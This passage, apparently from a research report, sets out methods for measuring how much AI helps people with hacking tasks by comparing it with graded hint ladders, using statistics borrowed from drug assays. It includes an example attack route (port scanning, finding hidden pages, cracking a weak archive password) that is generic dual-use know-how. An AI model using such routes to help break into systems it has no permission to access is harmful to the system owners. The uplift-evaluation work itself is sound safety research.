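Sol's intervals are rough because they come from only five runs in each condition, one for each version of the simulated city. But they are far apart, and Sol did better with the hint in every version. The hinted runs served as a positive control. They showed that an agent could deliver many lamps in the simulation, so an impossible task can't explain Sol's poor result without the hint.

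Opus did better than Sol without the hint but much worse than Sol with it. Ahmed and Khalil had written the hint to address Sol's mistakes and revised it twice while testing Sol. Opus usually failed because it ran out of lamp stands, and the hint included a warning that stands were scarce but no information on where to find more. The two models also ran in different agent software, and the researchers had developed the simulation with Sol, so the hint may not explain the whole difference.

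Hint writers in a human trial could make the same mistake. If they base their hints on the problems computer science students have in a pilot, the hints may suit those students better than the trial participants. The hint arm would then perform worse than the pilot suggested, and the AI would look stronger by comparison.

### Measuring help in bits

In 2024, Google DeepMind introduced a way to measure an expert's help without prepared hints. The agent proposes N possible next actions, and a human expert picks the best one. This choice supplies at most log₂ N bits of information. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

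When the expert picks one of eight proposed actions (N = 8), the choice gives the agent at most 3 bits, because three yes-or-no questions, each halving the options, are enough to single out one of eight. Five such choices in a task give the agent at most 15 bits.

The figure is a maximum because some choices are partly predictable. Suppose the expert has a 50% chance of picking the agent's favourite action, and the other seven actions share the remaining 50% equally. The choice then supplies about 2.4 bits on average. If everyone knew in advance what the expert would pick, the choice would supply none.

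Measuring help in bits lets evaluators add it up within a task and compare it across tasks, which is hard to do with hint levels. But bits measure how far the expert narrowed the options, which can differ from how much the expert's choice helped. For example, picking one program from a list of 256 supplies up to 8 bits. If someone would have tried the right program anyway, those bits help them less than a single bit that steers them away from an approach that would fail.

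Bits are also hard to convert into the chance that an agent would succeed alone. An agent that chose at random from eight proposals at each of five points would match the expert every time in only one of 32,768 attempts (8⁵). If two of the eight proposals would work at each point, it would succeed in one of 1,024 attempts (4⁵), or 32 times as often. A real agent also chooses better than at random and can often go back after a mistake. A calculation that treats the expert's path as the only one could therefore greatly underestimate an agent's ability.

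The measure suits agents better than people. An agent can easily list eight possible actions at every step, but a human participant would find this tedious and might learn something from making the list. The expert also can't supply an idea that is missing from the list, as a hint such as "Use nmap" does for a beginner.

### What carries over to people

A human trial can use the same fixed levels. It can also release hints when participants stall, although it is hard to tell when a person is stuck, whereas evaluators can count an agent's steps exactly. Counting the hints needed also works with people, as the human results in the escape games show.

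The size of a hint's effect does not carry over from agents to people. Liu and colleagues gave every agent the usual hacking tools, with short instructions for using them. Telling such an agent to use nmap would add almost nothing, but it could get a novice started. Conversely, an agent may get a great deal from the code that repairs a vulnerability, which would not help a novice who can't read it. Researchers therefore can't use an agent's results to decide how far apart the levels of a hint ladder for people are.

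Agents are also easier to test at every hint level, because evaluators can run the same model on the same task without a hint, then again with a hint and no memory of the first attempt. A person who has read a walkthrough can't unlearn it before attempting the task, so a human trial usually has to compare different people.

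## How to state an AI effect as a hint level

If a trial has a separate group for each hint level, researchers can express the AI's effect as a hint level by finding where the AI group's success rate falls among the hint groups' rates.

Let g(k) be the share of people without AI who solve the task at hint level k, and let a be the share who solve it with AI. The hint-equivalent level is the value of k at which g(k) = a. This level applies only to the task, time limit, type of participant and AI model tested.

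The invented trial in this section has 100 people in each of six groups. Its ladder has one more step than the earlier examples, so the full walkthrough is level 4.

| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved the task | 10% | 25% | 45% | 70% | 90% | 52% |

The AI group's 52% lies between levels 2 and 3. It is 7 points above level 2, and the gap between the two levels is 25 points, so the AI is 7/25 = 0.28 of the way up. Linear interpolation therefore gives a hint-equivalent level of 2.28. The general formula, where k is the level just below the AI group, is

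k + (a − g(k)) / (g(k + 1) − g(k))

Medical researchers use the same calculation. *Optimization of programmed intermittent epidural bolus volume for different concentrations of ropivacaine* describes a trial of pain relief in labour to find the dose volume that works for 90% of patients. The researchers interpolated between the two neighbouring volumes with success rates on either side of 90%.

A method for testing generic drugs comes even closer. *Dose Scale Analysis to Support Bioequivalence Assessment* (Hu, 2023), a presentation by an FDA statistician, explains how to compare a generic inhaler with the brand-name product. Researchers measure the response to a placebo, to two doses of the brand-name drug and to the generic. They fit a curve to the brand-name results and find the brand-name dose that would produce the same response as the generic. In Hu's illustration, the brand-name doses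 are 90 and 180 micrograms and the matching dose is 100 micrograms, or 1.11 times the lower one. Analysts use this method because the response does not rise in proportion to the dose and because patients can respond strongly to a placebo. Hacking trials have both problems, since each hint level helps by a different amount and some people solve the task unaided.

### How uncertain the level is

If 52 of 100 people solve a task with AI, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 42% to 62%. On the ladder, those rates correspond to levels 1.9 and 2.7. This range of levels is too narrow because it treats the hint groups' rates as exact, when each also comes from only 100 people.

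A bootstrap accounts for both kinds of error. The analyst draws 100 results at random from the AI group's 100 results, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some people's results appear several times and others not at all. The analyst does the same for every hint group, recalculates the hint-equivalent level and repeats the procedure thousands of times. The table shows three hypothetical redraws.

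| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | AI | Hint-equivalent level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 25% | 45% | 70% | 52% | 2.28 |
| Redraw A | 23% | 42% | 73% | 55% | 2.42 |
| Redraw B | 27% | 50% | 68% | 47% | 1.87 |
| Redraw C | 26% | 41% | 66% | 58% | 2.68 |

The middle 95% of the redraws run from about 1.7 to 2.8. The level 0 and level 4 groups hardly affect this interval, because the calculation uses only the two levels on either side of the AI group.

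If participants attempt several tasks each, the analyst should redraw participants, keeping each person's results together. Otherwise the bootstrap treats one strong participant's five successes as if they came from five people, and the interval usually comes out too narrow. Hu gives the same advice for drug trials in which each patient receives several doses, and also recommends using at least 1,000 redraws and choosing the software and interval method in advance.

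### Why 2.28 is only shorthand

Hint levels have an order but no fixed spacing, so a level of 2.28 does not mean 14% more help than level 2. Unlike bits, hint levels can't be added up. The number also depends on how the author divided the hints. If the author had left out level 1, the same AI result would be 1.28. If the author had added a hint between levels 2 and 3 that let 60% of people solve the task, it would be 2.47.

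The decimal has one exact meaning, as a mix of two hint levels. If 72 people received level 2 and 28 received level 3, about 52 of the 100 would solve the task, the same as with AI. But this describes only the group's average. About 52 would also have solved it if the AI had given 53 people help as good as the walkthrough and the other 47 no help. Researchers would need the chat logs to distinguish an AI that gives everyone moderate help from one that gives half its users nearly the whole solution.

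"Between levels 2 and 3" is a safer claim than 2.28 because it does not depend on how the levels are spaced, but it is still only the best estimate. The AI group did 7 points better than the level 2 group, with a 95% confidence interval from 7 points worse to 21 points better, and about one in six redraws puts the AI below level 2. The differences from the other two levels are clearer: the AI group did 27 points better than level 1 (14 to 40) and 18 points worse than level 3 (5 to 31). A careful report should therefore say that the AI helped more than level 1 and less than level 3, with a best estimate just above level 2.

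### Ladders that are flat, out of order or too short

Scores may not rise with every hint level. Suppose that level 3 in the invented trial had scored 43% instead of 70%, below level 2's 45%. An AI group that scored 44% would then match three hint levels, 1.95, 2.5 and 3.02.

The usual remedy, called isotonic regression, is to average neighbouring levels that are in the wrong order, which here gives 44% for both levels 2 and 3. The R package *bmd*, which estimates doses from their effects, includes a version that then interpolates. An AI group at 44% would now match the whole range from level 2 to level 3, and researchers should report it as such. *A non-parametric framework for estimating threshold limit values* warns that choosing a single point can bias the answer upward when the method merges neighbouring levels, and suggests using the whole merged range as a compromise.

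Averaging is reasonable if the reversal is due to chance, as a 2-point difference between groups of 100 easily could be. If level 3 scored 20 points below level 2, the level 3 text is probably wrong or confusing, and researchers should report the ladder as faulty instead of averaging.

The conversion is useless if success rates barely differ between hint levels. If the rates at the five levels are 10%, 11%, 12%, 13% and 14%, one extra success in an AI group of 100 would raise the AI by a whole level, and the bootstrap interval would probably cover all five levels. Researchers should expect this when a task has a floor effect that even the walkthrough does not remove.

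If the AI group does better than the walkthrough group, as a group with coding agents might, the result should be reported as "above level 4". The bootstrap should also count redraws above level 4 as "above level 4" rather than set them to 4, which would make the AI appear to match the walkthrough. *Determination of the 95% effective dose of remimazolam tosylate*, a commentary on an anaesthesia trial, criticises an interval extending far beyond the doses the researchers had tested, which their stated method should not have allowed. If the AI group does worse than the control group, perhaps because the AI misled people, the result should be reported as "below level 0".

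### A logistic model for several tasks and skill groups

Most trials use more than one task, and the tasks differ in difficulty. A logistic model can combine them. It works with the odds of solving a task, p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of solving it. A probability of 10% gives odds of 1 to 9. The model takes the logarithm of the odds, which is 0 at 50%, negative below that and positive above it:

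log(p / (1 − p)) = task + skill + help

The first term is higher for easier tasks, and the second is higher for stronger participants. The help term is 0 for people with no hints and no AI, and it has a separate value for each hint level and for AI access. The values for the invented trial can be calculated directly from its success rates.

| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | AI |
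|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds of solving | −2.20 | −1.10 | −0.20 | 0.85 | 2.20 | 0.08 |
| Help (shift from level 0) | 0 | 1.10 | 2.00 | 3.04 | 4.39 | 2.28 |

Interpolating between the shifts for levels 2 and 3 converts the AI's shift of 2.28 to a hint-equivalent level of 2.27, almost the same as the earlier level of 2.28. The AI's shift matches that earlier level only by coincidence. The model gives each level its own shift, so it doesn't assume that the levels are evenly spaced.

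The advantage appears when the tasks differ. If the shifts stay the same, the model predicts these success rates for a harder and an easier task:

| Task | Level 0 | Level 2 | AI | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 2% | 13% | 17% | 30% |
| Original | 10% | 45% | 52% | 70% |
| Easy | 40% | 83% | 87% | 93% |

The AI adds 15 percentage points on the hard task, 42 on the original and 47 on the easy one, although its effect corresponds to the same hint level on all three. A researcher who looked only at the percentage points might conclude that the AI is much worse at helping with hard tasks.

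The same applies to comparisons between skill groups. In the RAND trial, novices gained 18 percentage points on the easiest chain and technical participants gained 5. If novices went from 40% to 58% and technical participants from 90% to 95%, the log-odds would rise by about 0.7 in both groups. The real starting rates may have been different, but the gap between 18 and 5 points does not by itself show that the AI helped novices more. Percentage points are still the better measure of how many more people could carry out an attack.

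Pooling works only if the AI has roughly the same place on the ladder in every task and skill group. Researchers can check this by estimating a separate AI shift for each task and group, though these estimates will be imprecise in small trials. They should also check whether each hint level has a similar effect on different people. For a similar problem in drug trials, *Testing for similarity of dose response in multi-regional clinical trials* (2024) develops bootstrap tests of whether the dose-response curve in one subgroup is close enough to the curve for all patients.

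If nobody in the control group solves a task, the log-odds are minus infinity and the logistic model can't estimate the shifts from level 0 using that task alone. Interpolation still works if the AI group's solve rate lies between those of two hint groups. When participants attempt several tasks, the logistic model also needs a term for each person because one person's results are likely to be correlated. The bootstrap should redraw whole people for the same reason.

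### What drug assays assume

Drug laboratories have long used relative potency to express the strength of one preparation in terms of another. They measure the response to several concentrations of a reference material and of a test sample, then work out how much of the reference has the same effect as a given amount of the sample. If the relative potency is 2, 10 milligrams of the sample act like 20 of the reference, and 20 act like 40.

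This works because the sample "behaves as a dilution (or concentration)" of the reference, as *Analysis of Biological Assays*, a chapter of the US Pharmacopeia, puts it. In symbols,

F_T(z) = F_S(ρz)

where F_T and F_S are the responses to the test sample and the standard, z is the concentration and ρ is the relative potency. The two curves then have the same shape and the same upper and lower limits. When the concentrations are on a logarithmic scale, one curve is simply the other moved sideways.

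Laboratories check that the dose-response curves are similar enough before they report a potency. *Bioassays*, a text from Japan's drug regulator, PMDA, allows the calculation only if they are. *Harmonization of Multiple SARS-CoV-2 Reference Materials Using the WHO IS (NIBSC 20/136)*, which compared reference materials for Covid-19 antibody tests, left out every sample whose slope differed from the international standard's by more than 20%.

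A hacking trial can't run this check in the usual way. Hint levels are not quantities, so they can't meaningfully be multiplied by ρ. Most trials also test AI access as a single condition, which gives one success rate rather than a curve. Any rate within the ladder's range will match some point on it, whether or not the AI resembles a hint.

Environmental chemists face a similar difficulty when they express the effect of polluted sediment as an equivalent amount of dioxin. *Contribution of Priority PAHs and POPs to Ah Receptor-Mediated Activities* explains that the researchers could not test whether the curves were parallel, because nobody knows the concentration of the mixture. Most of the extracts also had a much smaller maximum effect than dioxin. The researchers made the conversion anyway, at a stated level of effect.

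### Testing whether the AI acts like a hint

AI access may not match a single hint level, because a checked hint is fixed and correct, whereas an AI answers questions, writes code, makes mistakes and sometimes refuses. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) studied the chat transcripts from a trial in which novices did laboratory work. They found that the mid-2025 models made several consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, and were much less reliable when people wrote poor prompts. The help a participant gets from an AI therefore depends on the model's version and on the participant.

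Researchers can test the comparison by changing the conditions. If the AI acts like a hint between levels 2 and 3, the AI group should also score between the level 2 and level 3 groups on other tasks, with other time limits and among people of other skill levels. Researchers could also vary the amount of AI, for instance by allowing some participants 5 messages, some 20 and others unlimited messages. That would produce something closer to a dose-response curve, although 20 messages may not help four times as much as 5.

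In the next invented example, the AI's place on the ladder changes with the task.

| Task | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | AI | Hint-equivalent level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a hidden service | 10% | 25% | 45% | 70% | 90% | 52% | 2.3 |
| Write a decoding program | 5% | 10% | 20% | 40% | 75% | 80% | Above 4 |
| Attack a login page | 10% | 25% | 45% | 70% | 90% | 16% | 0.4 |

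On the second task, the AI writes the program, which many people can't do even with written instructions. On the third, it usually refuses to help. Averaging the success rates over the three tasks gives a hint-equivalent level of 2.5, which is close to the result for the first task but far from the results for the other two. An attacker who needs a program would get far more help than the average suggests.

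*Characterizing non-constant relative potency* (2011) warns that toxicologists can mislead policymakers by using one potency figure for chemicals whose dose-response curves have different shapes. It recommends letting the figure vary with the dose or the response. The equivalent in a hacking trial is to report a separate hint level for each kind of task, and a pooled level only if the separate ones agree within a limit chosen beforehand.

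Each result should also name the model and the date, since newer AI may help far more, as Sperisen and colleagues concluded from their retest. Researchers could use the same hint ladder to measure a newer model, provided they recruit similar participants and run the hint groups again.

### Different outcomes give different levels

The same AI can match a higher or lower hint level depending on which outcome is measured. This table adds two more measures to the invented trial, whose task has five steps and a four-hour limit.

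| Outcome | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | AI | Hint-equivalent level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved within four hours | 10% | 25% | 45% | 70% | 90% | 52% | 2.3 |
| Solved within one hour | 2% | 6% | 15% | 35% | 80% | 45% | 3.2 |
| Average steps completed | 1.5 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 4.2 | 4.8 | 2.9 | 1.4 |

The AI does best on speed because it writes commands and code that people would otherwise have to work out from a hint. It does worst on partial progress because people who use it either finish or get stuck near the start. The 48 people who failed with AI completed about 0.6 steps on average, perhaps because the AI refused their first requests, while the 55 who failed with level 2 hints completed 1.9.

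Scoring partial progress could also favour the AI. Novices in the RAND trial gained most on the first questions, so the AI might have ranked higher on a measure that credits early steps than it did on completion of the whole chain.

Measuring speed as the share who finish within an hour counts everyone, unlike the RAND trial's speed ratios, which left out people who failed.

Partial credit also depends on how researchers define a step. In the original analysis of the laboratory trial, 56 of 60 people in the AI group got credit for choosing the right materials for one task. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the participants' notebooks and found that only 33 had used the right ones in their last attempt. Many had requested several materials, including the right ones, and then picked the wrong ones. Researchers running a hacking trial would make the same error if they gave credit for running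 the right tool without checking whether the participant understood the output.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends choosing one primary outcome before the trial and keeping it after seeing the data. Otherwise, with the figures in the table, a company that wanted to play down its model's effect could report level 1.4, while a critic could report 3.2. For a misuse trial, completion within a realistic time limit is probably the best primary outcome. The other outcomes are still worth publishing, with their own hint levels.

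### Claiming that an AI is equivalent to a hint

The lack of a statistically significant difference between an AI group and a level 2 hint group does not establish that the AI "is equivalent to a level 2 hint". In the invented trial, the difference is not significant (p = 0.32), but the AI could still be up to 21 points better.

The weaker the trial, the easier it is to find no significant difference. If 14 of 20 people solved the task with AI and 9 of 20 with level 2 hints, the 25-point difference would not be significant either, even though it equals the whole gap between levels 2 and 3. PMDA similarly warns that, in checks for similar curves, noisier data make it easier to conclude that two curves agree, and very precise data make it harder.

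This matters because uplift studies often report their results in this form. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists earlier studies of whether AI helps people with biological and other weapons. It summarizes a trial with 30 experts in three groups as "No significant uplift" and a laboratory trial with 8 people as "No evidence of uplift". Trials that small could easily miss a large effect.

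To support a claim of equivalence, researchers first choose a margin, the largest difference they would regard as unimportant. They then test whether the data rule out a larger difference in either direction. This requires the 90% confidence interval for the difference to lie entirely inside the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the method makes two tests, one at each end, each with a 5% risk of error.

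One sensible margin is half the distance to the nearest neighbouring level. Level 2 is 20 points above level 1 and 25 below level 3, so the margin is 10 points either way. An AI group within that margin would be closer to level 2 than to any other level. The 90% interval in the invented trial runs from 5 points worse to 19 points better. It extends past the upper margin, so the trial has not shown equivalence. It has not shown a difference either, because the interval includes zero. A larger trial that again found a 7-point difference would need about 1,500 people in each of the two groups to bring the interval inside the margin.

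Some laboratories have made this change. *Development of an In Vitro Test Method* describes a vaccine potency test whose developers at first relied partly on a non-significant result to show that the sample's curve was parallel to the reference curve. They later required the 90% interval for the ratio of the slopes to fall between 0.67 and 1.50, and the one for the ratio of the upper limits to fall between 0.50 and 2.00.

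The width of the margin is a matter of judgement. The trade publication Pink Sheet reported that the FDA set an interim range of 67% to 150% for generic albuterol inhalers, instead of the 80% to 125% it required of most generic drugs. Researchers in a hacking trial should publish their margin and the reasons for it before they collect results. They can use a pilot to estimate the distances between hint levels, because a margin based on the trial's own results would change with those results.

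Many safety claims need only one side of this test. A company can show that its model helps less than level 3 without showing that it matches any level. In the invented trial, the data support that claim because the whole 95% interval for the difference between the model and level 3 lies below zero. They would support a claim that the model helps no more than level 2 only if the company had said in advance that it would disregard an advantage of up to about 20 points. Almost nobody should accept that margin, since it would treat an AI most of the way to level 3 as no better than level 2.

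## How to build and run the hint arms

To express the effect of AI assistance as an equivalent hint level, researchers need hints of graded strength and groups of participants who reliably receive them. Most of the preparation is writing and testing the hints, while recruiting enough participants uses most of the budget.

### Writing the ladder

The author starts by solving the task on a clean copy of the machines and recording every command. The author then splits this solution into steps, each of which produces something the next one needs, such as a port number or a password. Each step gets a series of hints that reveal the goal, the tool, how to use the tool and finally the exact commands. The table shows the steps and hints for an invented task whose flag is in an encrypted archive on a server.

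| Step | Level 1: goal | Level 2: tool | Level 3: usage | Level 4: commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the website | A website is running on an unusual port. | Use nmap. | Make nmap try every port. | The full command and the port it finds |
| Find the archive | The archive is on a page that nothing links to. | Use gobuster. | Give gobuster the site's address and a list of common page names. | The full command and the page it finds |
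| Open the archive | The archive has a weak password. | Use John the Ripper. | Convert the archive to a format the program can read, then run it with a word list. | The full commands, but not the password |

Each level now adds the same kind of information at every step, which KYPO's adaptive variants did not do.

The researchers also have to decide when participants see each row. Someone who reads all of level 1 at the start learns the whole route, including the unlinked page and the weak password, before finding the website. The platform could instead show the hints for a step only when the participant reaches it. It would then need an intermediate flag for each step, and every group would need those flags, because participants also learn from them that they are on the right track.

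Hints should be clear and straightforward even if the task description is a bit vague, as Vykopal and colleagues advise. Someone other than the author should follow the level 4 text to the end on a fresh machine. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), a technician similarly completed the task with the supplied materials before any participant tried it.

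AI agents could do some of this checking cheaply. In *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run uplift studies, and one suggested using agents as extra participants in pilots. An agent may find a broken step or an unintended route, but it can't show how much a hint helps a beginner.

Pilot participants need the same skills as the trial's participants. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends asking them to think aloud, which shows whether they understand the instructions. It also recommends checking for floor and ceiling effects and testing the whole technical set-up.

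People given level 2 hints may do no better than people given level 1 hints. If they already knew the tool, the author can merge the two levels. If they misread the hint, the author can rewrite it. They may also be failing at a different step, in which case improving this hint will change little.

The difference may also be due to chance. With 30 people at each level, a hint that truly raises success from 45% to 55% would show no gain or a loss in about a quarter of pilots. Authors should revise a hint when they can see why it fails, not just because its score was low.

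### When level 2 means the same on two tasks

Hint levels built by the same rule can differ in strength from task to task. In the invented trial of the previous section, level 2 raised success from 10% to 45%, a shift of 2.0 on the log-odds scale. Suppose that on another task, where most people already know the tool, level 2 raises success only from 10% to 20%, a shift of 0.8. That is less than the shift of 1.1 from level 1 on the original task. An AI that matched level 2 on both tasks would have helped much more on the original task than on the new one.

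Calibration means measuring these shifts among people without AI. Researchers can then either rewrite the hints until the shifts are similar or report the shifts next to the levels. Reporting them is usually better, because rewriting hints after small pilots often means reacting to chance. A success rate of 45% has a margin of error of about 18 points either way with 30 people, and still about 7 points with 200. In most trials, the pilot can only help remove faults, so the calibration has to come from the hint arms themselves. It will apply only to people with skills similar to those of the participants.

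Some experts interviewed by Paskov and colleagues proposed shared libraries of standard tasks, which would spread the cost of development over many studies. Calibrated ladders would suit such a library well, since few teams would have the resources to calibrate one for a single trial. But the walkthroughs would have to stay private, or later AI models might be trained on them.

### Three ways to deliver hints

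| Delivery | What the participant gets | What the group's result estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed level | The same hints as everyone else in the group, from the start | The effect of that hint level |
| On demand | Whatever hints they choose to open | The effect of having the ladder available |
| Timed release | The next hint after a set time without progress | The effect of that release rule |

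Only groups with fixed hint levels give the success rates needed for the hint-equivalent formula, because an on-demand group ends up with a mix of levels. On-demand hints are still the right comparison for testing whether AI helps more than a training platform's existing hints.

People may also ask for too few hints. *Extending the Hint Factory for the assistance dilemma* (2020), a study of tutoring software, concluded that students need more hints than they request, but that the timing of hints matters more than their number. In its combined data, students who received more unprompted hints took longer and found less efficient solutions on a later test. This is only a correlation, but the researchers suspect the cause was hints that arrived at random times.

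Timed release gives help to people who would not ask for it, but the amount varies from no hints for someone who makes steady progress to the whole walkthrough for someone who keeps getting stuck. A timed-release group should not also be able to request hints, or participants will get both kinds of help. In *Enhancing a Student Productivity Model for Adaptive Problem-Solving Assistance* (2022), students whose software offered hints when it predicted a need still requested an average of 10 in addition to those offered, compared with 9 for students without these offers.

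A trial with fixed levels should put the hint in the task text, as KYPO's variants did, so that participants are unlikely to miss it. The screens should otherwise be the same in every group. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends giving the control group the same layout with the AI features disabled. The panel that holds the chat window in the AI group could hold the hints in the hint groups.

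Some people may still ignore the hint, particularly if they have to open it. Researchers should count them in their assigned group when analyzing the results. The invented figures below show why.

| | People | Solved the task |
|---|---|---|
| Control group | 100 | 25 |
| Level 2 group: opened the hint | 80 | 29 |
| Level 2 group: never opened it | 20 | 16 |

Of the 100 people assigned to level 2, 45 solved the task, 20 percentage points more than in the control group. Among the 80 who opened the hint, 29 (36%) solved it, so dropping the other 20 people shrinks the gain to 11 points. Most of those 20 were strong players who did not need help. The control group has strong players too, but the analyst cannot identify and drop them.

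Researchers can estimate the effect on people who opened the hint by dividing the 20-point gain by the 80% who opened it, which gives 25 points. This figure, called the complier average causal effect, is correct only if the hint made no difference to people who never opened it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends using it as a check and reporting the analysis by assignment as the main result. In that analysis, people in the AI group who never use the chatbot also stay in their group.

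### Counting the hints people need

A cheaper trial needs only two groups, one with AI and one without. Everyone starts without hints and gets the next hint after a set time without progress. The outcome is the number of hints each person receives before solving the task. Qian and colleagues used the same measure for AI agents in their escape games. The figures here are invented and assume 100 people in each group.

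| Hints received before solving | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 8 | 14 | 22 | 26 | 20 | 10 |
| With AI | 40 | 18 | 14 | 12 | 8 | 8 |

The median person needed three hints without AI and one with it. In random pairs of one person from each group, the person with AI needed fewer hints 63% of the time, the same number 14% and more 23%. These percentages depend only on the order of the hints, so they don't assume that each hint helps equally. People who never solved the task count as needing more than four hints.

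Counting hints avoids a floor effect, as in the escape games, so it might have separated the groups on the harder RAND chains. Counting them separately for each step would also show where the AI helped. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend splitting tasks into segments that people can attempt even if they failed the previous one, and the level 4 hint for a failed step can let them go on to the next.

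The weakness is that success after the first hint reflects both the AI's help and the hint's. In the table, 90 people finished without AI and 92 with it, so the final success rates show almost none of the AI's effect.

Something similar may have happened in the biology pilot. Romero-Severson and colleagues asked ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, none with laboratory experience, to insert a piece of DNA into bacteria and make them produce a protein. Five had ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five had only the internet. Experts offered help to anyone in either group who got stuck. On the first attempt, three people with ChatGPT and one without it completed all three days of work. People who failed could try again after brief guidance from an expert, and the totals rose to four with ChatGPT and three without it.

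The groups were far too small for the change to mean much, and the researchers warn that the control group's success is not "ground truth" because they helped participants. The help could also differ between the groups. One example they give is help writing another prompt, which is of no use to someone without a chatbot. Prepared hints would at least give both groups the same text, and a log would record how many each person received.

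The same hint can still help a person with AI more than a person without it. If the hint is "Use gobuster", someone without AI has to learn how the program works, while someone with AI can ask for the command. So if people with AI need two fewer hints, that doesn't mean the AI supplied what those two hints contain. Researchers also can't put the results of the group without AI into the hint-equivalent formula, because people received their hints only after failing for a while.

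People with and without AI can be compared cleanly only in the period before anyone gets a hint. In the table, 40 people with AI and 8 without it solved the task in that period. Researchers should report these figures separately and state how long people had to wait for a hint, because the wait affects the figures.

The timer should run from the last completed step, not the last command, because people with AI may paste in one suggestion after another without making progress. It is also better not to tell participants the exact waiting time, or some will stop trying and wait.

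### How many people a trial needs

To compare two success rates, p₁ and p₂, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

people. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided significance level of 5%. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, which means that the trial would detect a true difference of this size four times in five. To tell 45% from 60%, the calculation is 7.85 × (0.2475 + 0.24) / 0.0225, or about 170 people per group. A trial with a control group, four hint levels and AI would need about 1,020.

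This sample is much larger than those in most uplift studies. The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their experts had a median of 110 participants, and only three had more than 1,000. Dividing RAND's 157 participants into six groups would put about 26 in each, only enough to detect a difference as large as 45% versus 80%.

| Design | People needed |
|---|---|
| Six groups of equal size | 1,020 |
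| Six groups, with a larger AI group | 890 |
| Six groups, with a significance level of 0.5% | 1,730 |
| Four groups: control, level 2, walkthrough and AI | 680 |
| Two groups of the same size, counting hints needed | 340 |
| Crossover in which each person does six tasks | 119 |

Putting all the groups in one trial requires fewer people because, as *Correcting for multiple-testing in multi-arm trials* explains, several treatments can share one comparison group. Five separate trials that each compared AI with one of the other conditions would need 1,700 people. In a single trial, making the AI group larger than the others helps because every comparison uses it. With 275 people in the AI group and 123 in each of the other five, the comparisons are about as precise as with six groups of 170.

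*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter significance level of 0.5% for new claims about AI's effects, because early studies set precedents and the field has little prior evidence. This raises the number needed per group from 170 to 288.

Comparing AI with five other groups also creates five opportunities for a false positive. According to *Multiplicity adjustment approaches in publicly funded multi-arm trials*, medical researchers have not agreed on whether or how to correct for this. In *Multiplicity adjustments in parallel-group multi-arm trials sharing a control group*, Molloy, White and colleagues (2022) argue that researchers should not have to correct for it when the treatments are distinct. Hint levels are more like doses of one treatment, so this argument may not apply to them. Dividing the 5% false-positive rate equally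 among the five comparisons would raise the required size of each group to about 253 people.

Testing in a fixed order lets each comparison use the full 5% significance level. The researchers first test whether AI beats the control group, then whether it beats level 1, then level 2, and they stop at the first comparison that is not significant. In the previous section's invented trial, the comparison with level 1 would have been significant and the one with level 2 would not, which supports the claim that AI "helped more than level 1".

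The simplest way to reduce the number of participants is to drop hint levels. A trial with only a control group, level 2, the walkthrough and AI needs 680 people. It could show whether the AI ranks above or below level 2, but the gap between level 2 and the walkthrough is wide, so interpolating between them would be little better than guessing.

In a crossover trial, each participant works under several conditions in random order. Nobody can usefully attempt the same hacking task twice, so researchers pair each condition with a different task and rotate the pairings so that every task appears equally often under every condition. Comparing people with themselves removes most of the variation in skill. If one person's results on different tasks have a correlation of 0.3, a trial with six conditions needs 170 × (1 − 0.3) = 119 people, compared with 1,020 in six separate groups. Total working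 time falls by less because each person attempts six tasks. At four hours per task, the crossover trial takes 2,856 hours, compared with 4,080 for separate groups.

The main risk of a crossover design is carry-over, where one condition affects results in the next. Mills, Chan and colleagues (2009) consider the design best suited to treatments with short-lived, reversible effects (*Design, analysis, and presentation of crossover trials*). Drug trials leave a gap between treatments so the first can wear off, but people who have learned gobuster from a walkthrough will still know it a week later.

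In a simple crossover between AI and no AI, what people learn in the first session can distort the measured effect of AI. Suppose the true success rates are 52% with AI and 10% without. If people who had AI first learn enough to raise their success without it to 20%, the average success rate without AI will be 15%, and the measured effect will fall from 42 points to 37. Researchers could use only the first session, but with 119 people this leaves about 60 in each group. Testing for carry-over is also a poor safeguard, because such tests usually have too little power to detect it, as the statistician Stephen Senn argues in work cited by Mills and colleagues. People can also drop out between sessions, perhaps because the first was frustrating.

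A crossover is reasonable if the tasks require different skills. If the tasks share tools, keeping each person in one condition for several tasks is safer, although it requires more participants than a crossover.

Romero-Severson and colleagues would question the whole calculation. They argue that people and circumstances vary too much for uplift studies to rely on formal hypothesis tests, and that researchers should instead collect detailed descriptions of mistakes and progress. A small study that counts hints at each step fits this advice well and could show how an AI helps, but it could not support a claim that an AI gives no meaningful help.

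### Objections to hint arms

Prepared hints describe the challenge author's route and may draw people away from other routes that would work. Someone halfway through a valid alternative could lose an hour by switching. An AI can follow whatever route its user has started on, so the comparison may favour it for this reason alone. Researchers can reduce the problem by accepting the flag however people obtain it, recording the routes they take and writing extra hints for any common alternative that appears in the pilot. Even then, a hint-equivalent level refers only to help along the routes that the ladder covers. Uplift trials without hints have a related limitation. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues warned that finding no uplift on one route does not rule it out on the others.

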